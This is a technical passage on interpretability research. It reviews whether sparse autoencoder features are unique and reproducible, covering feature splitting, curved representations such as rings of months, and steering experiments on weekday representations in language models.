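Peng and colleagues postulate that the linear-feature equation holds exactly, with $M$ directions of which at most $K$ are active on any input. They call these *atomic features*, meaning the model's true features and not the atoms of any learned dictionary. The postulate includes a condition on the matrix $A$ whose columns are the true directions. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

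$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

Under this condition, no combination of $2K$ or fewer directions with nonzero weights adds up to zero. If one activation had two different descriptions with $K$ features each, their difference would be such a combination, so each activation can have only one such description.

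That leaves open whether a different list of directions could describe the same activations. The uniqueness theorem rules out many rivals if the features are *rich*, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs and no finite list of linear relations covers all the strengths they take. Any rival dictionary that also describes every activation exactly and meets the no-cancellation condition must allow at least $K$ active features per input. If it has the same size and the same limit $K$, it is the same dictionary. If it has fewer directions, some input needs at least $2K$ of them. A larger rival with the same limit remains possible.

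An informal example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, this person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and so has gained nothing over using "tree" and "sidewalk".

The proof starts by varying the strengths of $K$ true features, which fills a $K$-dimensional space. The rival has only finitely many sets of directions, and finitely many lower-dimensional spaces can't cover this space, so one of those sets must span all of it. The proof then considers two sets of true features that have only "tennis" in common. Their spaces meet in one line, and a rival of the same size must have a direction on that line. A counting argument based on Hall's marriage theorem deals with smaller rivals. If a rival always uses fewer than $2K$ directions at once, each true feature can be paired with a different rival direction,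 so the rival must have at least as many directions as there are true features.

The theorem depends heavily on richness. In Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes, a single combined direction such as "blue square" can replace two active directions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example isn't rich. No shape is red and blue at once, and the strengths never vary. If "blue" and "square" could vary in strength independently, one "blue square" direction couldn't describe both.

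### Recovering the commonest features first

Nobody knows $M$ for a real model, and any learned dictionary is probably too small. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*, about small dictionaries that fit the data only approximately. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ commonest. A well-trained dictionary of $m$ atoms, with the right limit on activity, recovers feature $i$ whenever

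$$p_i \ge C\, T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$.

This requires *regular* data, meaning that whenever one feature is active, any other feature must have at least some fixed chance of being absent. The strengths of the active features must also spread over their whole range, with no combination excluded or heavily favoured.

A dictionary containing only the $m$ most common true features would have an error of at most $K\,T(m)$, so a well-trained dictionary must have a low error too. It therefore reconstructs the common combinations of features accurately. Since nearby activations get nearly the same code, there is a small region in which the dictionary uses the same $K$ atoms for every activation. The region has $K$ dimensions, so those atoms must span almost the same space as the true features present there. Across many texts about tennis, these spaces share only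 the tennis direction. If tennis always appeared with England, the spaces would share a plane, and the dictionary could split it into two directions in any way.

The guarantee is numerically weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, it covers on the order of $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ features, or about 16 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and $m = 4{,}096$ atoms, ignoring constants. The frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma's SAEs would put $\alpha$ below 1, where there is no guarantee. The theory therefore predicts that "many" atoms will reappear in larger dictionaries, but it sets no number below which the prediction would fail.

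### Directions that reappear

The researchers embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages, and trained TopK SAEs in nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 atoms. The limit on active atoms rose with size, from 32 to 64 to 128. Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and each atom could have only one partner.

In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Chance can't explain this, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. The test is therefore more demanding than some others. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

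For the Gemini model, the researchers also retrained three dictionaries from a different random start.

| Atoms | Matched after a new random start | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

Atoms from the 32,768-atom dictionary reappear in larger dictionaries almost as often as they do in a retrained dictionary of the same size. When atoms fail to reappear in the larger dictionaries, most of the failures may therefore be due to random initialization rather than dictionary size.

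Common atoms were also more likely to reappear, as the recovery principle predicts. In the dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, a randomly chosen persistent atom was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time.

A stricter test compares atoms by the texts on which they are active. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activation strengths, 59.7% of the Gemini atoms and 66.4% of the Nemotron atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries persisted. In one set of simulations where the postulate was true by construction, an average of more than 90% persisted at every dictionary size, even with a threshold of 0.8. Part of the gap may come from using the wrong limit on activity for the real models, since the simulations used the correct one. The rest could come from features that don't fit the theory.

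To vary the data, they trained 16,384-atom dictionaries on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26 and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of collections. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and typically 1%. That baseline is easy to beat, because principal components are known to shift with the data. A better comparison is the table's result for dictionaries with twice as many atoms, where a new random start on the *same* data preserved only 54.5% of the directions. By that standard, 59% across different data is high.

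Agreement between the two embedding models was lower. Because feature directions can't be compared across the models, atoms are matched by how strongly they activate on the same texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. The matched pairs include features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. Peng and colleagues speculate that the true features belong to the texts and not to a particular model. If so, one would hope for more than 8% of atoms to match at the stricter threshold.

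### Broad features that vanish and return

A broad atom in a small dictionary may be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, an effect researchers call *feature splitting*. In one early case, an atom for text in base64, a way of writing data as characters, split into atoms for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting continued without end as dictionaries grew, there would be no fixed list of features to find.

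Peng and colleagues predict that the broad feature comes back once the SAE has enough atoms. They explain splitting with "molecules", SAE atoms that mix several true features. Suppose the true features are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every text about a pet concerns a cat or a dog. If the SAE has room for one atom, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of "cat" and "dog", which is active on all these texts. If it has room for two, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no atom is active on every pet text. If it has room for three, it can learn each true feature separately. But a text about a cat then needs two active atoms instead of one, so a tight limit on the number of active atoms can keep the features mixed.

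Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini model. In the 512-atom dictionary, one atom responded to at least 88% of the test words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048 atoms, the corresponding atom still responded to every "ah" word but to only 24% of "ab" words and 34% of "ap" words. Other atoms responded instead, including one that responded mostly to "ab" words but also to some other "a" words. At 131,072 atoms, a general "a" atom again responded to at least 93% of each group, alongside separate atoms for the four prefixes.

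Matching by direction can count an atom as persistent even when it fails as a detector. At the 2,048-atom stage, the "a" atom points in nearly the same direction as the one in the largest dictionary but misses most of the words it should detect. The activation figures of 60 and 66% are therefore safer to rely on than the headline 70%.

In a broader test, the researchers used word prefixes, cities with their countries and continents, and species names with their biological groups. For each category, they chose the single atom that best detected it on half of the items, then scored that atom on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest with a dictionary of 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. A larger dictionary offers more candidate atoms, which may explain some of the rise, but it doesn't explain a score that falls and then recovers.

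The return of the "a" feature also depends on the limit on active atoms, which doubled to 128 at exactly 65,536 atoms. When the smaller dictionaries had the same limit, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active atoms. They offer the molecular account only as an illustration. It treats the largest dictionary's atoms as the true features, which makes them pure by definition, but a larger dictionary might divide them again.

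Families like "pet" and "dog" aren't rich, so their directions aren't unique. "Dog" never occurs without "pet", so one can subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "dog" direction and compensate by making "pet" stronger whenever "dog" is active. This changes neither the sum nor the texts on which each feature is active. A separate theorem still guarantees that large dictionaries recover those activity patterns.

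### Earlier evidence against a fixed list

In earlier studies, larger dictionaries seemed to agree less, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. They found that 42% of 32,768 atoms matched between two runs on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, and that the share fell as they added atoms. After nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no match in any of the others, and some of these had clear meanings. In the embedding results, the percentage of matched atoms also falls as dictionaries grow, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856. One would expect both trends if each dictionary contained a growing core of common features and a faster-growing remainder that depends on the run.

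Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence of such a core in GPT-2. Stable atoms were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. They also collected atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

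The molecular account conflicts more directly with *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, by inserting atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the atom carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the atom duplicated information already there. Larger SAEs contained both kinds of atom. On its own, this result is consistent with a list of features that grows with the size of the SAE.

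But some atoms in the larger SAEs resembled several atoms in a smaller one, as if they were combinations. To break these down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" atom into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of such parts picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time. So here the large dictionary holds combinations of simpler parts found in the small one, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found between their small and largest dictionaries.

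The limit on activity could reconcile the two. The SAEs in the GPT-2 study ranged from 3,072 to 98,304 atoms, but all had 42 to 44 active on average, so the larger ones could use their additional atoms only by forming compounds, unless they activated more at once. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. An atom like "Einstein" may therefore be a true feature of its own mixed with broader ones, like "dog" mixed with "pet".

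If so, allowing more active atoms should help. In GPT-2, however, the share of unstable atoms rose from 5.3% to 11.8% when Gerasimov and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 80, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. In the embedding study, raising the limit from 32 to 128 for the 4,096-atom Gemini dictionary cut its persistent share from 72.6% to 58.7%. The theory depends on a number $K$ that nobody has measured, and either overestimating or underestimating it seems to cause problems.

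### How curved features would do on the same tests

The structured-function account predicts some of the same results. Tiles can seem to persist when only their directions are compared, as with the 7 and 28 atoms on a circle. A tiled ring would therefore count toward the 70%, although it is not a set of fixed features. Tiles can also seem to persist between dictionaries trained on different data, as long as both have enough atoms on the ring.

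Comparing activation strengths distinguishes the accounts better. Each of the 28 tiles covers only about a quarter of the inputs covered by its counterpart among the 7, so the correlation between them is roughly $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, below the threshold of 0.7. About 60% or more of the atoms persist by this measure, which is evidence against SAEs continuing to divide *most* features of an embedding into finer tiles. The result is still compatible with a minority of curved features, and with curved features whose number of tiles stops growing.

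The test of hierarchies could further distinguish the two accounts, but the researchers applied it to categories such as letters, countries and biological families, where hardly anyone expects a curve. Applying it to a scale, such as time, would be more informative. If an atom for "the 1980s" disappeared as atoms for single years replaced it, then reappeared alongside them, that would favour linear features over tiling.

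Peng and colleagues examined two cases that others describe as manifolds. They embedded the 366 dates of a leap year and kept only the strengths of twelve month-related atoms in the largest Gemini dictionary. A plot of these strengths showed the same kind of structure as the full embeddings. Eight colour-related atoms gave a similar result for 374 vivid colours. The researchers chose the atoms and filtered the colours by inspection. They conclude that correlated linear features are enough to produce a manifold.

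However, the order of the months must then come from overlap between atoms. If each atom were active only in its own month and at the same strength, every pair of months would be equally far apart and no ring could appear. Overlapping tiles would also look like atoms that overlap with their neighbours around a cycle, so the plots fit both accounts.

### Whether a circle meets the conditions

A circle centred on zero can't satisfy the postulate. For every activation $x$ on it, the opposite point $-x$ is also an activation. If each has a description with at most $K$ non-negative strengths, adding the two descriptions gives a combination of at most $2K$ directions that sums to zero, which the postulate forbids. The three colour directions in the example by Ivanitskiy and colleagues also fail, because equal amounts of red, green and blue sum to zero.

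Moving the circle off centre removes the contradiction. Let $c$ be a vector that all dates have in common, perpendicular to the plane of the circle, and let $e(\theta)$ be the point at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1. Draw a triangle around the circle with corners at the angles $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3$, 120 degrees apart. Then

$$c + e(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1+\cos(\theta-\varphi_i)}{3}\,\big(c + 2\,e(\varphi_i)\big).$$

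This is an exact linear description with three fixed directions (apart from scaling them to length 1) and non-negative strengths. But all three are active at almost every point. The data are not regular, because one corner is present without another only at isolated points. They aren't rich either, since no input combines a single corner with $K-1$ unrelated features. Turning the triangle by any small angle gives another exact description of the same size, so the theorem's conclusion fails along with its conditions. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that a ring consists of atomic features.

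A dictionary with one direction per month can also conflict with the no-cancellation condition, which requires any $2K$ true directions to be linearly independent. If $K$ is 2 or more, a three-dimensional space can hold at most three such directions. Twelve month features therefore satisfy the postulate only if their directions span twelve dimensions, and they violate it if those directions lie close to the three dimensions of an off-centre ring. Measuring how many dimensions the twelve atoms' directions span would directly test the two accounts against each other, but the analysis of dates deliberately used only the atoms' strengths.

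Crowding of this kind also explains why SAEs failed to recover twenty directions packed into one plane in the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. Real activations look much less extreme. The unstable atoms in GPT-2 had an effective rank of about 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, against 80% for the stable ones, so they occupied somewhat fewer dimensions than the stable atoms but far more than the two in a plane.

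### From embeddings to inner layers

Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test, and there are two reasons to expect a different result there. First, richness is at least plausible for an embedding because it summarizes a whole text, which may well mention both Monday and Thursday, while the residual stream at the word *mercredi* mostly concerns one day. Second, an embedding is a final output that users compare with other embeddings. Later layers of a text-generating model still have to use the activations in its middle, and some of those layers may need to count forward from Wednesday.

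Stability may also depend on depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable atoms generally falls towards the later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, which suggests that final embeddings would have relatively few. Paulo and Belrose, however, found less agreement in the earliest layers and the last one.

Even in embeddings, the tests show only that independent dictionaries contain many of the same directions. Peng and colleagues did not measure how changing a feature affects which texts a search returns, so a direction could be perfectly reproducible and still make no difference to what the model is used for.

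## Why circles and curves appear in representations

Peng and colleagues couldn't check whether correlated linear features produced the shapes in their plots, because nobody knows the true features of an embedding model. Researchers who generate their own data, or calculate word vectors directly from word counts, can work out why a ring forms and whether it requires a circular feature.

### Twelve months in too few dimensions

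*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses the small network from the 2022 experiments on superposition, which compresses and rebuilds a list of features $z$, with the same loss, $\lVert z - \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W z + b) \rVert^2$. The difference is in the data. Each of the twelve entries of $z$ is 1 if a document mentions a particular month and 0 otherwise, and neighbouring months tend to appear together. To generate a document, the researchers pick a time of year $\theta$, expressed as an angle, and include the month at angle $\varphi_k$ with probability

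$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\cos(\theta-\varphi_k)+c)}} .$$

With the paper's default values, $\beta = 5$ and $c = -2$, a document set in March has a 95% chance of mentioning March, 91% for February, 12% for June and almost zero for September. The average document mentions about four months.

If $w_i$ is the direction for month $i$, the network rebuilds that month as

$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 z_i + \sum_{j \ne i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle z_j + b_i\Big).$$

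The sum over the other months is the interference. It is just noise when features are independent, but here a mention of February is evidence for March, so a positive overlap between their directions helps. With only two dimensions and no ReLU, the best solution spaces the months around a circle, with overlaps of $\tfrac16\cos(\varphi_i-\varphi_j)$. Leaving aside the offset $b$, March gets a value of 0.17 in a document that mentions only March. In a document that mentions every month from January to May, March gets 0.62 and September gets −0.62, which a ReLU would set to zero.

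Prieto and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 12. With fewer than six, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, as the 2022 networks had done with independent features. With twelve, each month had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that correlated features sometimes merge into one. The months form a circle instead of merging because two directions capture most of their shared variation while keeping them apart.

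Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours circles. Giving each of the twelve months its own direction of length 1 takes weights whose squares add up to 12, while projecting all twelve onto a plane takes a sum of only 2.

The researchers then trained a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions on real text, using lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. The directions for the months again formed a circle in the two dimensions where they varied most. "Christmas" pointed the same way as "December", which helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". Yet a linear decoder could recover which months a passage mentioned with an $R^2$ of 0.98. This would have been very unlikely if the months had occupied only a plane, so the network stored twelve distinguishable features, and the circle shows only part of their arrangement.

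Weekdays formed circles with a different collection of web text, and months formed circles in a two-layer transformer. The transformer had to list the words it had seen so far, which is closer to the original compression task than to next-word prediction.

So a ring can form even when every feature is one-dimensional. However, the synthetic months all depend on one hidden angle, the time of year. A supporter of the structured-function account could fairly say that the ring appears because the researchers built a circle into the data.

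### How word counts produce waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the ring from word counts alone. They start with a table $M$ that compares how often two words appear near each other, $P_{ij}$, with how often they would do so by chance, $P_iP_j$:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

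An entry in the table is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a standard method for learning word vectors, approximately finds vectors whose dot products match this table. The best match uses the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue, which is the rescaling factor.

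Suppose the words are the four seasons, and that a season has an entry of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&1\\ 1&2&1&0\\ 0&1&2&1\\ 1&0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives $(2,0,-2,0)$, and multiplying it by $(0,1,0,-1)$ gives $(0,2,0,-2)$, so both lists are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2. They are a cosine wave and a sine wave sampled four times a year. Once scaled, they give spring the coordinates $(1,0)$, summer $(0,1)$, autumn $(-1,0)$ and winter $(0,-1)$, four points on a circle. The list $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue 4 and gives all the seasons the same extra coordinate, which moves the circle away from the origin. The last eigenvector, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, has eigenvalue 0, so it contributes nothing.

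The same thing happens with any number of items $n$, as long as the entries depend only on the separation $s$ between two items. Two items at equal distances on either side of item $j$ then have equal weight, and

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(j+s)}{n}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(j-s)}{n} = 2\cos\tfrac{2\pi ks}{n}\,\cos\tfrac{2\pi kj}{n} .$$

Multiplying the table by a wave with $k$ cycles therefore gives the same wave times a constant. The matching sine wave has the same constant, so the two coordinates have equal size and trace a circle. The slowest wave dominates if items that are further apart co-occur less. If instead opposite seasons had an entry of 1 and neighbours 0, the leading eigenvector would be $(1,-1,1,-1)$, which groups spring with autumn and summer with winter.

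In Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics, the entries for pairs of months depend mainly on how far apart the months are, and fall off roughly exponentially with that distance. Karkada and colleagues use this pattern to predict the faster waves too. A wave that goes around twice a year bends the ring of months into a saddle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that those years stand out from their neighbours. These kinks are good evidence that the text shapes the curve, because nothing in a purely abstract notion of time would make it bend there.

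In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the analysis of months on a smaller Wikipedia sample. Separation alone accounted for 87% of the variance in the table's entries for months. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the measured ones, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. They also extended the theory to symmetries other than cycles. For example, chord statistics in 371 Bach chorales change little when every chord shifts by the same interval, or when an inversion swaps major and minor chords. For these symmetries, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The measured chord vectors matched this prediction with a similarity of 0.98.

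### A time of year shared by many words

The circle of months depends on more than how often months appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence count for every pair of months with the number expected by chance, and word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. A much smaller table, with only the months and ten seasonal words, was also enough to recover the order, but replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work.

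"Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Many words carry information about the time of year in this way, so together they determine the leading waves, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects them. The linear-feature account can describe this as many overlapping directions, but the structured description is shorter because one function of the time of year predicts all the overlaps.

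The proofs apply to word vectors, where word counts fully determine the result. For language models, the evidence is that activations in Gemma 2 2B had the predicted arrangement for months and years, but the researchers did not retrain a language model on altered text. Language models also use context in a way that word counts can't capture. For example, "May" sits out of place on the ring when it appears alone, because it is also a verb, but moves towards its proper position over the layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

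In this theory, the months form a ring even without compression, when the vectors have as many dimensions as they could use. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the ring disappears once there are enough dimensions. The difference comes from the training objective. Perpendicular directions are ideal for rebuilding a list of words, but they don't work when dot products have to match word counts. Shi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider the training objective and the statistics of the features when interpreting a shape. Since a language model has neither of these objectives, finding a ring in a very wide model doesn't tell us whether the model needs it for a computation.

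Waves in a plot are also weak evidence by themselves. Researchers usually draw these plots with principal component analysis (PCA), and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that PCA turns even a random walk into smooth waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", which can arise just because neighbouring points are similar. An open, rippled curve of years may therefore show little more than that nearby years have similar vectors. A closed ring of months is somewhat more informative because December also has to be close to January.

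### Distance along the curve

If a curve represents a concept, distances along it should reflect distances between the concept's values. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates with the number of days between them. They assume that each value corresponds to one point on the manifold, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two points depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, falling as $1 - \kappa d^2$ for some constant $\kappa$.

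The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the points for two values a small distance $d$ apart are about $\sqrt{2\kappa}\,d$ apart. Adding up these small distances along a path gives their theorem that the length of any path on the manifold is proportional to the length of the corresponding path between values. The distance between concepts can therefore be recovered by measuring along the curve, whereas a straight line through activation space can cut across it.

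They tested this on text embeddings from OpenAI and on activations from GPT-2. For dates, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days around the calendar. For colours, the fit to distance around the colour wheel was weaker. GPT-2 represented the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order, but the distances between their representations did not match the number of years between them. The correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Wider spacing for recent years is plausible because people write more about them, but the researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed.

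The smoothness assumption conflicts with the exponential decline that Karkada and colleagues measured. If the similarity between nearby values that differ by $d$ falls as $1 - d/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a constant, the distance between their vectors grows with the square root of $d$. Cutting a step into four equal parts makes each part half as long as the original, so the measured length doubles, and it keeps growing with every further cut. Keeping only the slowest few waves makes the curve smooth again. This may help explain why Modell and colleagues generally had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before distances fitted, although they suspect that the remaining dimensions contain further meaning.

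They also suggest why a network might benefit from bending a curve into extra dimensions. On a flat ring centred on zero, no single dot product can be high for both June and December, because they are on opposite sides. If the ring also has a wave that repeats twice a year, one dot product can pick out both months. Word counts predict the same wave even if the network has no use for it, so the bend doesn't show whether later layers use it.

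### One circular feature or twelve linear ones

All three explanations can be stated in terms of either account. Prieto and colleagues start with linear features, but the correlations that produce their ring come from a single angle. Karkada and colleagues' formula for turning a time of year into a vector is what the structured account calls a feature, but each word still has one fixed vector. Modell and colleagues assume the structured account, but twelve linear features could also pass their distance test if their directions overlapped more for neighbouring months.

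A plot of the ring isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the overlap between two months is $1 + \cos(\varphi_i - \varphi_j)$, and each month also has a private component, perpendicular to everything else, with a squared length of 10. Neighbouring months are then 81 degrees apart, so each month nearly has its own direction. PCA still produces a perfect circle, but it accounts for only 26% of the variance between months. Researchers should therefore report how much of the variance lies outside the ring.

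Texts that mention two months would provide a more decisive test. Twelve linear features can be active in any combination, whereas a single circular feature has one position at a time. On a flat, centred ring, the vectors for March and September add up to zero, as do those for June and December. If the two pairs can be told apart from a network's activation, the activation must contain more than a position on that ring. If they can't, even though the text mentions both months clearly, that favours a single circular feature. The test suits a vector that summarizes a whole passage, since a language model can otherwise store the two months at different tokens.

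It also matters whether the model uses the positions between known values. The 365 dates of the year fill in the ring of months, but *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that a curve drawn through the seven weekdays may pass through regions that the model never uses.

Researchers can also remove the correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, and another to give the direction from one American city to another. No pair of inputs appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not explain any structure. The networks still learned circles of numbers and a map of cities. When the researchers kept only the directions in the networks' representations that encoded sines, cosines or map coordinates, accuracy was still 94% for addition and 93% for cities. When they removed only those directions,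 accuracy fell to 3% and 22%. These networks needed the coordinates for their tasks, so here the structured account describes what they use to compute.

The same check is harder in a language model, where the months are correlated in text and also useful for answering questions about dates. Removing sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because seasonal words would still produce the ring. Even a ring that comes from word counts may become useful later in training, if other layers learn to read an angle from it.

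## Days of the week: a ring or seven separate states

Most tests of whether later layers read an angle have used one example, the days of the week. Three teams worked on it between 2024 and October 2026. The first found the ring and changed a model's answers by changing the position on it. The second moved activations gradually around the ring, and the answers changed gradually too. The third looked for anything a model stores between adjacent days and found almost nothing.

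### Measuring whether a feature comes apart

Real activations are irreducible, in the sense that Engels and colleagues gave the word, only to a degree. The researchers therefore use two numbers to measure how nearly a two-dimensional feature splits into simpler parts. The *separability index* is

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the feature's coordinates after a rotation, and $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. If the index is 0, some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The *mixture index* is

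$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(\,|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\,\Big),$$

which is the largest share of the points that fit into one thin, straight band. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. If two features are never active together, their points lie on two lines, and the band can cover whichever line holds more of them, so the index is at least 0.5.

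Engels and colleagues measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 for the days of the week in GPT-2. The separability index is higher and the mixture index lower than for typical groups of SAE atoms, so the days look comparatively hard to split. But the mixture index hardly distinguishes a ring from seven separate points. It would be about 0.22 for an evenly filled ring, and about 0.29 for seven evenly spaced points because a straight band can cover two of the seven. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't require continuity.

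### Finding the ring in a dictionary

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions in SAEs for GPT-2 and for Mistral 7B, an open language model. They then rebuilt activations from one group of atoms at a time and plotted the results. They ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The groups for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. With another way of combining the two scores, months dropped to 105th. The scores help narrow the search, but a person still has to recognize the shape.

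In the plots, the days sat in order at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between neighbouring days. The distance from the centre varied with a third direction, which the researchers interpret as intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

The search found few other interpretable shapes. Engels and colleagues don't know whether this is because models have few such features, because most have more than two dimensions, or because grouping atoms by direction misses them.

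### Changing the day changes the answer

The next experiment tested whether models use the ring. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", combining each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the ring but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give. A model can therefore have a ring without being able to use it for this task, which is expected if word statistics alone can produce rings.

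For the two models that could do the task, the researchers fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variance to a circle. They used it to write a different day's position into the activation at the day's token, and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

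The plane the researchers found by grouping SAE atoms also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, changing the position in that plane left the old answer's score 2.01 below the new one's, compared with 2.58 for a map fitted to the task. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted map had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the plane wasn't an accident of the fitting procedure.

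They also tried positions that the model never produces, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the radius of the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, the most likely answer depended mainly on the angle. The later layers therefore respond to both coordinates together, and no single direction through the ring would have the same effect.

However, the experiment doesn't show that positions *between* the days mean anything. Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with seven fixed directions, one per day, and the model picks the day with the highest score. Its answers would also divide the plane into seven sectors. A map of the most likely answer can't distinguish this from a layer that reads a continuous angle, because there are only seven possible answers.

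The evidence for continuity came from a smaller test. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early phrases lay slightly towards Sunday and the late ones slightly towards Tuesday. That is the right order, but they didn't test whether the model used these shifts.

### A curve through seven averages

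Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved activations all the way around the ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), a study mainly from Goodfire. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then joined the seven points with a cubic spline, a smooth curve through every point.

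They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$ as

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\big\rVert ,$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. As Goodfire describes it, the outputs form seven clusters in a rough circle, because the neighbours of the right answer receive more probability than days further away.

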